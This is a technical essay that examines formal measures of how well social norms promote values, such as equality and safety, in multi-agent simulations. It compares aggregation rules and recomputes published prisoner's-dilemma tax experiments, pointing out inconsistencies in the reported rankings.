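In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) derive how far a norm promotes a value from judgements about the action it regulates. For each value, someone judges how praiseworthy it is to perform the action (*p*) and how praiseworthy it is to skip it (*q*), both on a scale from -1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value to the degree (*p* - *q*)/2, and a prohibition to the degree -(*p* - *q*)/2. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's score, and the decision-maker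 chooses the fraction.

Their example concerns agents who come across litter on their way somewhere. Cleaning up litter that blocks the way has *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0 for civility, so an obligation to do it scores 0.4. For timeliness the judgements are -0.5 and 0.5, which gives -0.5. With civility counting double, three candidate norms compare as follows:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
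| Agents must clean up litter in their way | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all litter they see | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick litter out of their way | -1 | 1 | -1 |

The last row shows how much the two approaches can differ. If agents could already kick litter aside, and permission does not make them do it more often, the paths stay the same, so the norm's alignment relative to having no norm is 0 for both values. Serramia and colleagues give it -1 for civility. They also set the fraction for permissions to 1 in this example, which is hard to defend because allowing agents to kick litter then scores the same as ordering them to do it.

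Their method has the opposite limitation to that of the alignment measure. They require the score to depend only on the type of norm and on the judgement of the action. An order to clean up litter therefore promotes civility to degree 0.4 whether everyone or nobody obeys it, and whether the streets are filthy or spotless.

The method of Serramia and colleagues needs no simulation. They apply it to answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey, to decide whether to permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce. The method recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. For adoption, permission scores 0.56 in Sweden but only 0.07 in the Czech Republic. These scores summarise what respondents think of the actions, and the calculation does not include how a ban would affect the children or the couples. An outcome-based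 measure would need a model of those effects, which would be very hard to build.

Serramia and colleagues single out the 2019 measure as an exception in a literature that usually leaves the link between norms and values undefined. But they disagree with it in claiming that formalising value alignment requires formalising moral judgements of actions, which the measure does not do. They also call their own approach "inherently utilitarian", whereas Montes and Sierra had called its predecessor deontological. Both labels have some basis, since the scores come from judgements of actions rather than observed outcomes, but the choice among norms maximises a sum.

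Sileno and Zurek distinguish meeting a requirement from promoting a value. In their model, conduct either satisfies an obligation or violates it, given the relevant facts, but it can promote a value to a greater or lesser degree. Norms therefore act as constraints on conduct, and values act as objectives to pursue within those constraints. Everyone may pay their taxes, for example, and society may still become less equal. Sileno and Zurek warn that norms may fail to promote the values they are meant to serve, and they treat checking for this as a separate task. The alignment measure suits that task, but the 2023 scores do not, because they would stay the same if a norm worked against the value it was meant to promote.

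How much the two approaches differ depends on what the state records. Serramia and colleagues (2018) give the example of wearing dark clothes at a funeral, a convention they say promotes respect. To measure its alignment with respect, a designer has to decide what counts as a respectful state. If the state records what the mourners wear, and dark clothes score well, alignment rises with the number of people who follow the convention. The designer is then still assuming that dark clothes are respectful, but makes that judgement when scoring states rather than when assessing the norm. If the state records whether the bereaved family feels respected, the designer needs evidence about how families react, and the clothes may make no difference.

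## Combining preference changes into one number

Once the designer has settled the paths and the preference function, it remains to combine the scores of the transitions. Written out in full, the average that Sierra and colleagues use is

Algn(*n*, *v*) = Σₚ Σₜ Prf(*s*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ) / Σₚ length(*p*).

The outer sums run over the paths *p* of the normative world. The inner sum runs over the steps *t* = 1, 2, 3, … of each path, where *s*ₜ₋₁ and *s*ₜ are the states before and after step *t*.

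If "all paths" is meant literally, the average can give some transitions more weight than others. Under the 2019 definition, any stretch of a path is also a path, so a world with the single run *s*₀ → *s*₁ → *s*₂ → *s*₃ contains six paths: three of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 3. The middle transition lies on four of them and the other two lie on three each, so the middle one gets 40% of the weight and the others get 30% each. In a world with a cycle, there are infinitely many paths and the formula is undefined. Sampling paths of the same length from the same starting point avoids both problems.

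Equal weights also make the result depend on how finely the designer divides events into steps. In the salary example, an untaxed payday scored 0.4 and a taxed one 0.3. Suppose the designer models the taxed payday as two transitions, one for receiving the salary (0.4) and one for paying the tax (-0.1). The total is still 0.3, but the average drops to 0.15. Although the amount of tax is the same, its relative alignment falls from -0.1 to -0.25.

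### Steps that cancel

With a change form, where Prf(*s*, *s′*) = *f*(*s′*) - *f*(*s*), most of the sum disappears. The scores along a path of length *l* add up to

[*f*(*s*₁) - *f*(*s*₀)] + [*f*(*s*₂) - *f*(*s*₁)] + … + [*f*(*s*ₗ) - *f*(*s*ₗ₋₁)] = *f*(*s*ₗ) - *f*(*s*₀).

The intermediate scores cancel, as they do around a cycle. Averaging over paths of length *l* therefore gives

Algn = (expected final score - expected initial score) / *l*.

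Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove a general version of this result for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They compare it to a conservative force in physics. The work a hiker does against gravity depends only on the heights where the hike starts and ends, not on the route, and a sum of score differences likewise depends only on the first and last states.

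So with a change form, the 2019 formula includes every transition, but its result does not depend on the states in between. Two runs of a two-round prisoner's dilemma show this. Both start from (0, 0), which by convention counts as perfectly equal. In the first run, α defects alone and then β defects alone, so the totals go from (0, 0) to (9, 0) to (9, 9). The 2019 equality formula scores these steps -1 and 1, which average 0. In the second run, both players cooperate twice, and the scores are 0 and 0. Both runs average 0, although halfway through the first run α had 9 and β had 0.

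Because of this cancellation, the 2019 and 2022 definitions rank two norms the same way if the preference function has a change form and the norms start from the same state and run for the same number of steps. The initial score and the division by *l* then affect both norms equally, so the norm with the better expected final score ranks higher under either definition. Only the scale and the position of zero differ. When Montes and Sierra began scoring only the final state in 2021, they wrote that this approach does not consider how the system got there, but with a change form the original approach doesn't either. Switching to final states can therefore change the ranking of such norms only if the designer was using another kind of preference function.

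A level form is one such function. Here Prf(*s*, *s′*) = *f*(*s′*), nothing cancels, and the same formula gives

Algn = the expected value of [*f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂) + … + *f*(*s*ₗ)] / *l*,

the average score of the states visited after the start. Under the equality formula from 2020, the run through (9, 0) averages 0 and the cooperative run averages 1.

The average level can also be written in terms of changes. An improvement in the first step raises the score of all *l* states that follow, while an improvement in the last step raises only one. For a path of three steps, the average level equals the initial score plus the first change, plus two thirds of the second, plus one third of the third. Using a level form instead of a change form therefore means adding the initial score and giving early changes more weight than late ones.

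The step-payoff formula for personal gain, 2*r*/9 - 1, behaves more like a change form. The rewards *r* add up to the player's total gain, so the formula's average is 2/9 of the average gain per round, minus 1. A player who collects 30 over ten rounds gets -1/3 whether the money came steadily or all at the end. The steps of the 2019 relative gain formula do not cancel, as the cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back showed, and its average does not measure average quality.

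### Two norms that change places

An example with one three-step path per norm shows how much depends on the rule for combining scores. Under norm A the state scores are 0, -0.2, -0.2 and 0.6. Under norm B they are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Norm A might be a reform that makes things worse for two years before improving them, and norm B a measure that helps a little every year.

| Rule | Norm A | Norm B | Better norm |
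|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| Final score | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Average level | 0.07 | 0.20 | B |
| Worst state after the start | -0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| Sum of changes, discounted by 0.5 per step | 0 | 0.175 | B |
| Sum of changes, discounted by 0.9 per step | 0.448 | 0.271 | A |

The first two rows must agree because of the cancellation. The third disagrees with them because people under A spend two of the three years worse off than at the start. If the state reached under each norm then stayed the same, A would overtake B on average level in the fifth year, so the disagreement depends partly on how many years are counted.

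The choice between these rules depends on whether the intermediate states matter in themselves. While a city builds a bridge, hardly anyone cares how useful the half-finished bridge is, so the final score is a sensible summary. If the states are years of people's lives, a bad second year is still bad even if the third turns out well. A designer who uses the change form with equal weights implicitly treats the intermediate states as unimportant in themselves. If they chose that form because it looked like the natural reading of "preference change", they may never have considered the question.

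In their 2022 article, Montes and Sierra also mention the minimum over all visited states as an option. It suits values for which a single bad state is unacceptable, but the minimum must be taken along each path before averaging across paths. Suppose a norm produces two equally likely paths, one whose states score -0.5 and then 0.5, and one whose states score 0.5 and then -0.5. Each path has a minimum of -0.5, so the average of the minimums is -0.5. Averaging across paths first gives 0 at each step and therefore a minimum of 0, which hides the bad states. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, report that an early method for maximising a program's peak reward made a similar mistake by swapping the order of the maximum and the expected value.

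Tang and colleagues write about reinforcement learning, where the usual goal is to maximize a discounted sum of rewards. In a small environment, they show that taking the sum, mean or maximum of the same rewards leads to different preferences among three possible courses of action. They also list cases where something other than the sum is appropriate, such as peak performance in the search for new drugs and the worst outcome in self-driving. They propose changing the rule that combines the rewards and leaving the rewards themselves alone, since rewriting a reward function by hand is notoriously difficult.

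The same advice makes sense for alignment. A designer who dislikes the verdict for norm A could change the state scores until norm B wins, but the scores would then no longer describe how good the states are. It is cleaner to keep the scores and say openly that the worst state counts. Changing the rule is even easier for alignment than for a learning program. Tang and colleagues' learning method requires rules that can be computed recursively, one reward at a time, but someone measuring alignment can simulate a set of paths and apply any rule to them afterwards.

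Sierra and colleagues also suggest that one could look at the variance of the preferences, in case one prefers a steady increase to a fluctuating one. Norm A's changes are -0.2, 0 and 0.8, with a variance of about 0.19, and norm B's changes are all 0.1, with a variance of 0. Variance alone doesn't measure alignment, because a norm that made things worse by 0.1 every year would also have a variance of 0, so it has to be used to adjust the average. If the designer subtracts the variance multiplied by some penalty from the average, B scores higher than A once the penalty exceeds about 0.54, but the definition of the value doesn't determine what the penalty should be.

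A designer who wants steadiness also has to compute the variance within each path. If half the paths under a norm improve by 0.3 at every step and the other half decline by 0.1 at every step, the variance within each path is zero, but the variance over all transitions together is 0.04. That variance comes from inequality between paths, which may well be worth measuring, rather than from fluctuation within them.

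### Weighting the near or the distant future

Discounting multiplies the change at each later step by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the discounted sum is Δ₁ + γΔ₂ + γ²Δ₃, where Δₜ is the change in step *t*. For norm A this is -0.2 + 0.8γ², since its second change is 0, and for norm B it is 0.1 × (1 + γ + γ²). Norm B has the higher sum when γ is below about 0.73, and norm A does above that.

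B can win here because discounting prevents the steps from cancelling completely. An intermediate state's score is added at one weight and subtracted at a slightly smaller one, so a fraction 1 - γ of the added amount remains. The lower γ is, the more the early states count.

Discounting can also be done in a way that preserves the cancellation. Jenner and colleagues study rewards of the form γ*f*(*s′*) - *f*(*s*), where the discount factor γ also applies to the later state within each step. When these rewards are discounted and added, the intermediate terms cancel again, leaving γˡ*f*(*s*ₗ) - *f*(*s*₀). With γ = 0.5, norm A gets 0.075 and norm B gets 0.0375, and A scores higher at every factor above 0. Two designers could therefore both say that they discount changes by one half and still disagree about which norm is better.

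The second method makes a poor preference function, however. An agent that compares a state with itself should be indifferent, but remaining in a state that scores 0.6 would get 0.5 × 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.3. On a path that never ends, the term with the final state shrinks to zero as long as the state scores are bounded. Every norm that starts in *s*₀ then receives the same total, -*f*(*s*₀), so the measure can't distinguish between norms. The same property makes such terms useful in reinforcement learning, where a programmer can add them to a reward to speed up learning without changing the best course of action, a technique called potential shaping.

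Researchers disagree on whether earlier or later states in a path should get more weight. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) offer a discount factor below 1 for cases where short-term alignment has priority. Sierra and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states in the distant future, because these might be more important. They also suggest giving extra weight to states that are important for some other reason, whether or not they are preferable.

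Weights that grow slowly may not change which norm scores higher. If the three states after the start have weights 1, 2 and 3, norm B still has the better average level, 0.23 to 0.20. If the weights double at each step (1, 2 and 4), norm A has the better average, 0.257 to 0.243. Putting all the weight on the last state gives the 2022 definition. The first few steps matter most for a rule about evacuating a burning building, and the later ones probably matter most for a fishing quota, so one set of weights is unlikely to be right for every norm.

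### Averaging each path first

Barez and Torr, by contrast, average within each path before they average across paths:

Algn(*n*, *v*) = (1 / number of paths) × Σₚ [Σₜ Prf(*s*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ) / length(*p*)].

They describe the result as an average across all transitions in all paths, a description that also fits the 2019 formula. The two formulas agree when all paths have the same length, but otherwise their results can differ in sign. Suppose one path has a single step that scores 1, and another has nine steps that each score -0.2. Pooling the ten transitions gives (1 - 1.8)/10 = -0.08. Averaging the path averages gives (1 - 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

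With a change form, there is a good argument for pooling. The score changes on the two paths add up to 1 - 1.8 = -0.8, so on average a path ends 0.4 below where it began. The pooled average is the total net change divided by the total number of steps, so it always has the same sign as the net change. The average of path averages can have the opposite sign, and here it is 0.4 even though the world has become worse on balance.

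Pooling has its own weakness, because it gives less weight to paths that bad events cut short. Suppose half of all car trips end in an accident after two steps, scored -0.2 and -0.4, and the other half last 18 steps without incident, all scored 0. The pooled average is -0.6/20 = -0.03. If the safe trips last 98 steps instead, the pooled average moves to -0.006, although a driver who sets out is just as likely to crash as before. The average of path averages is -0.15 in both cases. Traffic statistics have the same ambiguity, since a road can have few accidents per kilometre and many per trip. A passenger deciding whether to get in would want the per-trip figure, while someone comparing the danger of two stretches of road would want the per-kilometre figure.

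### A car that stays safe

Barez and Torr illustrate their version with a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. They list three transitions with their probabilities:

| Transition | Action | Probability | Score for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe → safe | Drive slow | 0.9 | 0 |
| Safe → unsafe | Drive fast | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| Unsafe → accident | Drive fast | 0.6 | -0.4 |

They then compare two norms, "always drive slow" and "drive fast when safe". The first gets 0. For the second, they report an average of about -0.22 over four possible paths, but they spell out only one, from safe to unsafe to accident. Its average is (-0.2 - 0.4)/2 = -0.3.

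The value -0.22 is hard to derive from the listed transitions. A car that starts safe and drives fast can follow two paths, one that stops at unsafe and one that continues to the accident. Their averages are -0.2 and -0.3, so the formula gives -0.25. Adding a path that stays safe and a path that goes from unsafe to the accident brings the result closer, with path averages of 0, -0.2, -0.4 and -0.3 and a mean of -0.225. But staying safe is listed only for slow driving, which the norm rules out for a safe car, and the other added path starts at unsafe, not safe.

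Another reading also produces four paths. Each of the two fast transitions has a probability below 1, and no listed transition accounts for the remainder, so this reading assumes that the car otherwise stays in its current state. After two steps, a car that began safe has either stayed safe throughout, become unsafe in the second step, become unsafe in the first and remained so, or had an accident. The averages of these paths are 0, -0.1, -0.1 and -0.3. Their mean is -0.125 if every path counts equally and about -0.19 if the paths are weighted by probability. Both means are negative, so the ranking of the two norms stays the same, but the size of the gap depends on which paths one uses.

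The 0 for slow driving also needs an assumption. Barez and Torr say that the car remains safe, but they list the probability of this as only 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 leads to the unsafe state, the first step has an expected score of -0.02. Their formula treats all paths as equally likely and does not use the probabilities, though they mention using them as a possible extension.

But if slow driving keeps the car safe, it gets the same score of 0 as a norm that leaves a wrecked car in the middle of the road forever. A change form cannot distinguish the two cases because it measures only how much better one state is than another, not how good either state is. Adding the same constant to every state score leaves all the differences unchanged.

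This is a serious limitation for a value like safety, since most safety rules exist to keep a good situation from getting worse. When two cities are compared by their alignment with road safety, a city whose streets stay safe scores 0, while one whose deadly streets have become slightly less deadly scores higher.

Relative alignment deals with part of the problem. The alignment of slow driving relative to "drive fast when safe" is 0 - (-0.22) = 0.22, which credits slow driving for the harm it prevents. This works because both norms start with the same safe car. It does not help with the two cities, which have different starting points and no common alternative, so the designer needs to look at each city's level of safety as well as the change.

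A norm also gets credit for preventing harm only if the comparison norm would have allowed that harm. Two norms that both keep the car safe have a relative alignment of 0 to each other, even if one does so by a wide margin and the other by luck. The measure could distinguish them only if the state recorded something like the distance to the car in front.

### Adding up without dividing

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave out the division by length in both of their 2026 papers. They define the alignment of a trajectory, which is a path with its actions recorded, as the sum of a reward over its steps. The result can be any real number, not just one from -1 to 1.

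One of their examples is a choice between two car routes. For the value of efficiency, which they measure by travel time with a minus sign, a route through the city centre scores -1.8 and a slower motorway route scores -2.1. If the city route had six road segments and the motorway route ten (invented numbers), dividing each score by the number of segments would give -0.30 for the city and -0.21 for the motorway. The slower route would then score higher because the map divides it into more segments. When the steps are parts of one task and the total matters, as with travel time, the sum is the right thing to compare.

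In their simulation of firefighters in a burning high-rise, choosing between the sum and the average makes little difference. The agents act for up to 50 steps, and each action has one reward between -1 and 1 for professionalism and another for proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible. Over a full 50-action run, the sum is 50 times the average, so both rank full runs in the same order.

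Sums are misleading when a path can end early and the rewards are mostly negative. Suppose a careful trip takes 20 steps at -0.1 each, for a total of -2, while a reckless trip has one step at -0.1 and then a crash at -1 that ends the trip, for a total of -1.1. The reckless trip has the higher sum because the crash avoids 18 further steps at -0.1. The careful trip has the higher average, at -0.1 compared with -0.55. With positive rewards, sums favour longer paths instead, since ten steps at 0.1 add up to as much as one step at 1.

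Length also affects what a program learns from people's judgements. For each pair of trajectories that experts compare, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the experts prefer the first. With alignments *a* and *b*, this number is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), so it depends only on the difference *a* - *b*. If two trajectories of 50 actions have rewards that add up to 5 and 4, the formula gives 0.73, a clear preference. With the averages, 0.10 and 0.08, it would give 0.505, close to indifference. The first trajectory would still rank higher, but the program would learn from a much weaker preference.

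The same cancellation limits what such a program can learn. If all the routes in the training data share an origin and a destination, we can assign each road segment an arbitrary number and add to the reward of every step the next segment's number minus the current one's. Along any route, these additions cancel except at the two ends, so every route's total shifts by the same amount and comparisons between routes stay the same. The altered rewards therefore fit the experts' judgements exactly as well as the original ones. A designer can use the learned rewards to compare whole routes between those two places, but may learn very little from the reward for a single street about how well driving down it serves the value.

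## Two experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The first two papers on the measure tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 2019 experiment varied the norms and kept the players' behaviour fixed, while the 2020 experiment varied the players' strategies and kept the rules fixed. The game is small enough that many of the results can be calculated exactly, and some of the published results do not match the exact calculations.

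### Three taxes on the same game

Sierra and colleagues compare no tax (n0) with two taxes on the gains from each round. The incremental tax (n1) takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6 and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The fixed tax (n2) takes a third of every gain. The players α and β then receive the following amounts:

| Round | No tax (n0) | Incremental tax (n1) | One-third tax (n2) |
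|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Only α defects | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The tax revenue disappears from the game, so neither tax can make anyone richer. A tax can narrow the wealth gap between the players only by taking more from the richer one.

The incremental tax also removes the players' common reason to cooperate, because two cooperators now get 3 each, the same as two defectors. A player still gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (3 rather than 0). Losing the common reason to cooperate doesn't change how the players in the experiment behave, because they don't respond to the payoffs.

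In four of the five setups, one player repeats a single action for the whole game and the other picks at random between cooperating and defecting. In the fifth, both players pick at random. For each norm, Sierra and colleagues simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds.

### Four readings of equality

They scored the games from α's point of view, using four formulas for what α might mean by equality. The first is the fall in relative inequality, called "equality change" below. The other three use α's relative gain, which is its gain in the round divided by its new total (totals never fall in this game).

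**Equality-weighted gain** multiplies that share by how equal the players are after the round:

Prf(*s*, *s′*) = (1 - |*x′* - *y′*| / max(*x′*, *y′*)) × (*x′* - *x*) / *x′*.

**Gain difference** subtracts β's relative gain from α's and halves the result:

Prf(*s*, *s′*) = ½ × [(*x′* - *x*) / *x′* - (*y′* - *y*) / *y′*].

**Own gain** is α's relative gain by itself and leaves β out altogether.

Sierra and colleagues regard someone who holds the first formula as a strong supporter of equality and someone who holds the second or third as a moderate one.

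They publish no alignment values, only rankings of the three norms. In the table below, ">" means better aligned and "=" means a tie.

| Formula | α cooperates, β random | α defects, β random | α random, β cooperates | α random, β defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality change | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 | n1 > n0 = n2 |
| Equality-weighted gain | all tie | all tie | all tie | n1 > n0 = n2 |
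| Gain difference | all tie | all tie | all tie | n1 > n0 = n2 |
| Own gain | n0 > n2 > n1 | misprinted | all tie | n0 = n1 > n2 |

The misprinted entry has both a tie sign and a "better than" sign between n1 and n2. When both players choose at random, the reported result is a three-way tie under every formula.

Sierra and colleagues conclude from these rankings that a strong supporter of equality should favour the incremental tax whatever the players do. Moderate supporters favour it only if β always defects and so earns more than α. Otherwise they have no favourite. If both players choose at random, society is egalitarian anyway, so no norm stands out.

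### Recomputing the result for strong supporters

The numbers below are recalculated from the published payoffs and formulas, not taken from the paper. The assumptions are that both players start with nothing, inequality at (0, 0) counts as 0, and a random player cooperates half the time.

Take the first pairing, in which α always cooperates. If β defects in *k* of the ten rounds, the untaxed game ends with 60 - 6*k* for α and 60 + 3*k* for β. Relative inequality is then

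9*k* / (60 + 3*k*) = 3*k* / (20 + *k*).

Under the incremental tax, the totals are 30 - 3*k* and 30 + *k*, and relative inequality is 4*k* / (30 + *k*). If β defects five times, for example, relative inequality is 0.600 without the tax and 0.571 with it. The averages over all values of *k*, weighted by their probability, are 0.590 without the tax and 0.564 with it.

Equality change scores each round by how much inequality falls, so the intermediate values cancel along each path. The alignment is therefore the initial inequality minus the final inequality, divided by the ten rounds. This is -0.0590 for no tax and -0.0564 for the incremental tax. The reported order is correct, but the gap is only 0.0026. Both values are negative because the players start equal and can only become less so.

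The gap is this small because the incremental tax has two effects that nearly offset each other. It cuts the lead that β gains by defecting alone from 9 to 4, but it also cuts each player's gain from a cooperative round from 6 to 3, and a given lead matters more when the players earn less together. The ratio of the lead to the cooperative gain therefore falls only from 3/2 to 4/3. If the tax on a gain of 9 were 4 instead of 5, the ratio would rise to 5/3, and the strong supporter of equality would prefer no tax.

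The case for the tax is clearer when the fixed player always defects. The players then earn the same amount only when both defect, and each gets 3 with or without the tax. The tax therefore reduces the fixed player's lead in the other rounds without changing earnings in the equal ones. It raises the alignment from -0.0730 to -0.0564.

Swapping the players' names doesn't change relative inequality, so these two calculations cover all four pairings, and the first line of the reported table is correct. It is less clear that the winning norm is desirable. If both players always cooperate, every norm scores 0 on equality change, but each player ends the ten rounds with 60 when there is no tax and 30 under the incremental tax.

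### Rankings that do not fit

The one-third tax multiplies every gain by 2/3. All four formulas use ratios of totals and gains, so if the players start with nothing, the factor of 2/3 cancels and n2 must tie with n0 everywhere. But the published rankings for own gain put n0 above n2 in two pairings.

Alignment with own gain is the same under all three norms. The random player's choices don't depend on earlier rounds, so after *t* rounds the latest round, like every other, has contributed 1/*t* of α's total on average. If α earns something in every round, the expected scores are therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which average 0.293 over ten rounds, whatever the size of the gains. If α sometimes earns nothing, because it cooperated while β defected, the average is a little lower. Neither tax turns a positive gain into zero, so the average falls by the same amount under all three norms. For example,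 when α always cooperates against a random β, all three have an alignment of 0.224.

This problem is more serious for the formula than for the table. If a designer used own gain to measure how a tax affects personal wealth, and started the players at zero, they would find a 99% tax exactly as well aligned as no tax.

The same reasoning applies to gain difference, which is half of α's relative gain minus half of β's. The norms must tie in all four pairings, so the reported win for the incremental tax when β always defects should be a tie. This win also conflicts with another entry in the same line. Gain difference changes sign when the players swap places, so each norm's alignment when β always defects is minus its alignment when α always defects. If the incremental tax is best in the first case, it must be worst in the second, but the reported result there is a tie. The conflict arises whenever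 both players start with the same amount, whether or not it is zero.

For equality-weighted gain, the expected score in round *t* is 1/*t* times the expected equality after that round. It makes no difference which of the two players is α, so there are again only two cases to calculate:

| Equality-weighted gain | No tax or one-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed player cooperates | 0.133 | 0.137 |
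| Fixed player defects | 0.111 | 0.137 |

The incremental tax is better in all four pairings, whereas Sierra and colleagues report this for only one. Their conclusion about moderate supporters of equality therefore fails with both moderate formulas. The incremental tax is always better with one formula and never better with the other.

### When both players choose at random

The last reported result is that every formula gives a tie when both players choose at random. This is correct for gain difference and own gain but wrong for equality change. A hand calculation over two rounds is enough to show the error.

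There are sixteen equally likely sequences of actions. Under either norm, six of them leave the players equal. In the untaxed game, the other ten split as follows: in two, the richer player has 18 and the other has nothing; in four the totals are 12 and 3; and in four they are 15 and 6. Expected inequality is

(2 × 1 + 4 × 9/12 + 4 × 9/15) / 16 = 0.4625.

Under the incremental tax, two of the 16 sequences leave one player with nothing and eight leave the players with 7 and 3, so expected inequality is (2 × 1 + 8 × 4/7) / 16 = 0.411. Dividing by the two rounds gives alignments of -0.231 without the tax and -0.205 with it.

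For the ten rounds used in the experiment, the alignments are -0.0279 and -0.0234. The difference of 0.0045 is larger than the difference of 0.0026 that was taken to favor the tax when one player always cooperated.

Two players with the same prospects seldom finish a game with the same total, so a norm can still reduce inequality under random play. After ten rounds, the richer player's lead averages 28% of that player's total without the tax and 23% with it. The paper's explanation is instead that random play leads to an egalitarian society, which no norm can improve on. Averaging the totals over many games before calculating inequality would indeed show no gap, but the definition scores each path first and then averages the scores.

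### Choices the paper leaves unstated

Sierra and colleagues do not say how much money the players start with, what the program does with 0/0, or how small a difference counts as a tie. Any of these could have affected the rankings, but none clearly explains the whole table.

Starting wealth is the most promising candidate. If each player starts with 1, a larger gain is a larger share of the new total, so own gain begins to reflect the taxes. When α always cooperates, the alignments become 0.202 for no tax (n0), 0.194 for the one-third tax (n1) and 0.186 for the incremental tax (n2), which is the published order. When β always defects, they are 0.186 for n0 and n1 and 0.172 for n2, again in the published order. When β always cooperates, however, the published result is a tie, but the alignments are 0.274 for n0, 0.256 for n1 and 0.265 for n2, slightly further apart than in the first case.

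Giving 0/0 a fixed value has little effect on how the norms compare. With equality change, 0/0 occurs only in the first round and does so under every norm, so any fixed value shifts all three alignments equally. With own gain, it occurs for as long as α has earned nothing, which is equally likely under each norm. A program that instead adds a small constant to every denominator can change the comparison, because the gains then no longer cancel exactly.

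No single threshold fits the figures for players who start at zero. A gap of 0.0026 would have to count as a difference, while gaps of 0.0045 and 0.025 count as ties. Estimates from simulated games also contain sampling error, which matters for the smallest of these gaps but hardly for the largest. Without the original program, there is no way to tell what happened. The ranking for strong supporters can be trusted when one player's action is fixed, because it follows from the definition without simulation. The other rankings shouldn't be used as evidence about the taxes.

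### Equilibria of alignment

In their equilibrium paper, Montes and Sierra (2021) keep the untaxed payoffs and ask what happens when players choose their strategies with a value in mind. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the history of the game. They treat a strategy as part of an agent's own decision-making, not as a norm.

They adapt two ideas from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can get a higher reward by changing only their own action. An **alignment equilibrium** replaces rewards with alignments and actions with strategies for the whole game. It is a combination of strategies (*e*₁\*, …, *e*ₖ\*) such that, for every agent *i* and every alternative strategy *e*ᵢ,

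Algnᵢ(*e*ᵢ\*, the others' strategies) ≥ Algnᵢ(*e*ᵢ, the others' strategies).

Each agent's alignment is with the value that agent cares about, so one player may value equality while the other values personal gain. If the game lasts one round and the rewards serve as preferences, the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibria always exist in games with finitely many players and actions, provided players may randomise. Montes and Sierra leave open when alignment equilibria exist.

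A combination of strategies has **Pareto optimal alignment** if no other combination gives some agent a higher alignment without giving another a lower one. An equilibrium need not have this property, since all the agents may be stuck in a situation that they could only improve by moving together. (The "value-norm equilibrium" proposed in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* is something else: a state in which a system's norms agree with its members' values.)

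The experiment starts at (0, 0) and samples 10,000 games of ten rounds each. It measures equality with the level form, based on the Gini index, and personal gain with the step-payoff form.

### Players with fixed odds of cooperating

In the first set of simulations, each player cooperates with a fixed probability in every round. For personal gain there is no need to simulate anything. If α cooperates with probability *p* and β with probability *q*, α's expected reward per round is 3 - 3*p* + 6*q*, so

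Algn(α, gain) = -1/3 - (2/3)*p* + (4/3)*q*.

Cooperating always lowers a player's own alignment and raises the other player's by twice as much. In the only equilibrium, neither player ever cooperates, and each has an alignment of -1/3. If both always cooperated, each would have 1/3, so the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal. Montes and Sierra report the same result. They also find that mutual defection is the equilibrium when one player cares about gain and the other about equality. The player who cares about gain defects regardless, so the other can keep outcomes equal only by defecting too.

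When both players care about equality, Sierra, Montes and colleagues report infinitely many equilibria, one for every pair of equal probabilities of cooperating. They reason that α does best by matching β's probability, and vice versa. This is true when β always cooperates or always defects, but not in general.

Suppose β cooperates in 90% of rounds. α's alignment with equality over ten rounds is 0.78 if α does the same and 0.83 if α always cooperates. (Both figures are again recalculations.) Two players who each defect at random 10% of the time seldom defect in the same round, so α can defect as often as β and still act differently from β in some rounds. Always cooperating removes one of the two sources of inequality, α's own defections.

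A more general argument shows that the reported set of equilibria is too large. The two players always have the same alignment with equality. At an equilibrium where both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, a small change by either player alone has no first-order effect on that alignment, so a small change by both has none either. If every matching pair were an equilibrium, alignment would therefore be the same for all of them. But it is 1 when both players always cooperate and well below 1 when both cooperate with probability 1/2.

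This affects Montes and Sierra's remark that caring about equality does not encourage anyone to cooperate more, only to act like the other player. It does encourage more cooperation with a partner who usually cooperates, and more defection against one who usually defects.

### Players who react

In the second set of simulations, β still cooperates with a fixed probability, but α reacts to the previous round. Under tit-for-tat, α copies β's last action. Under "mostly cooperate", α defects only if both players defected last time, and under "mostly defect", α cooperates only if both cooperated. In the first round, α tosses a coin. These are the reported equilibria:

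| α's value | β's value | α's strategy | β cooperates | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always | Yes |
| Gain | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Never | No |
| Gain | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Never | No |
| Equality | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always | Yes |

Montes and Sierra conclude that when both players care about equality, giving α a reactive strategy moves the equilibrium towards cooperation. They also conclude that when the players care about different values, α's value decides the outcome. They attribute this to α being the player who responds to events.

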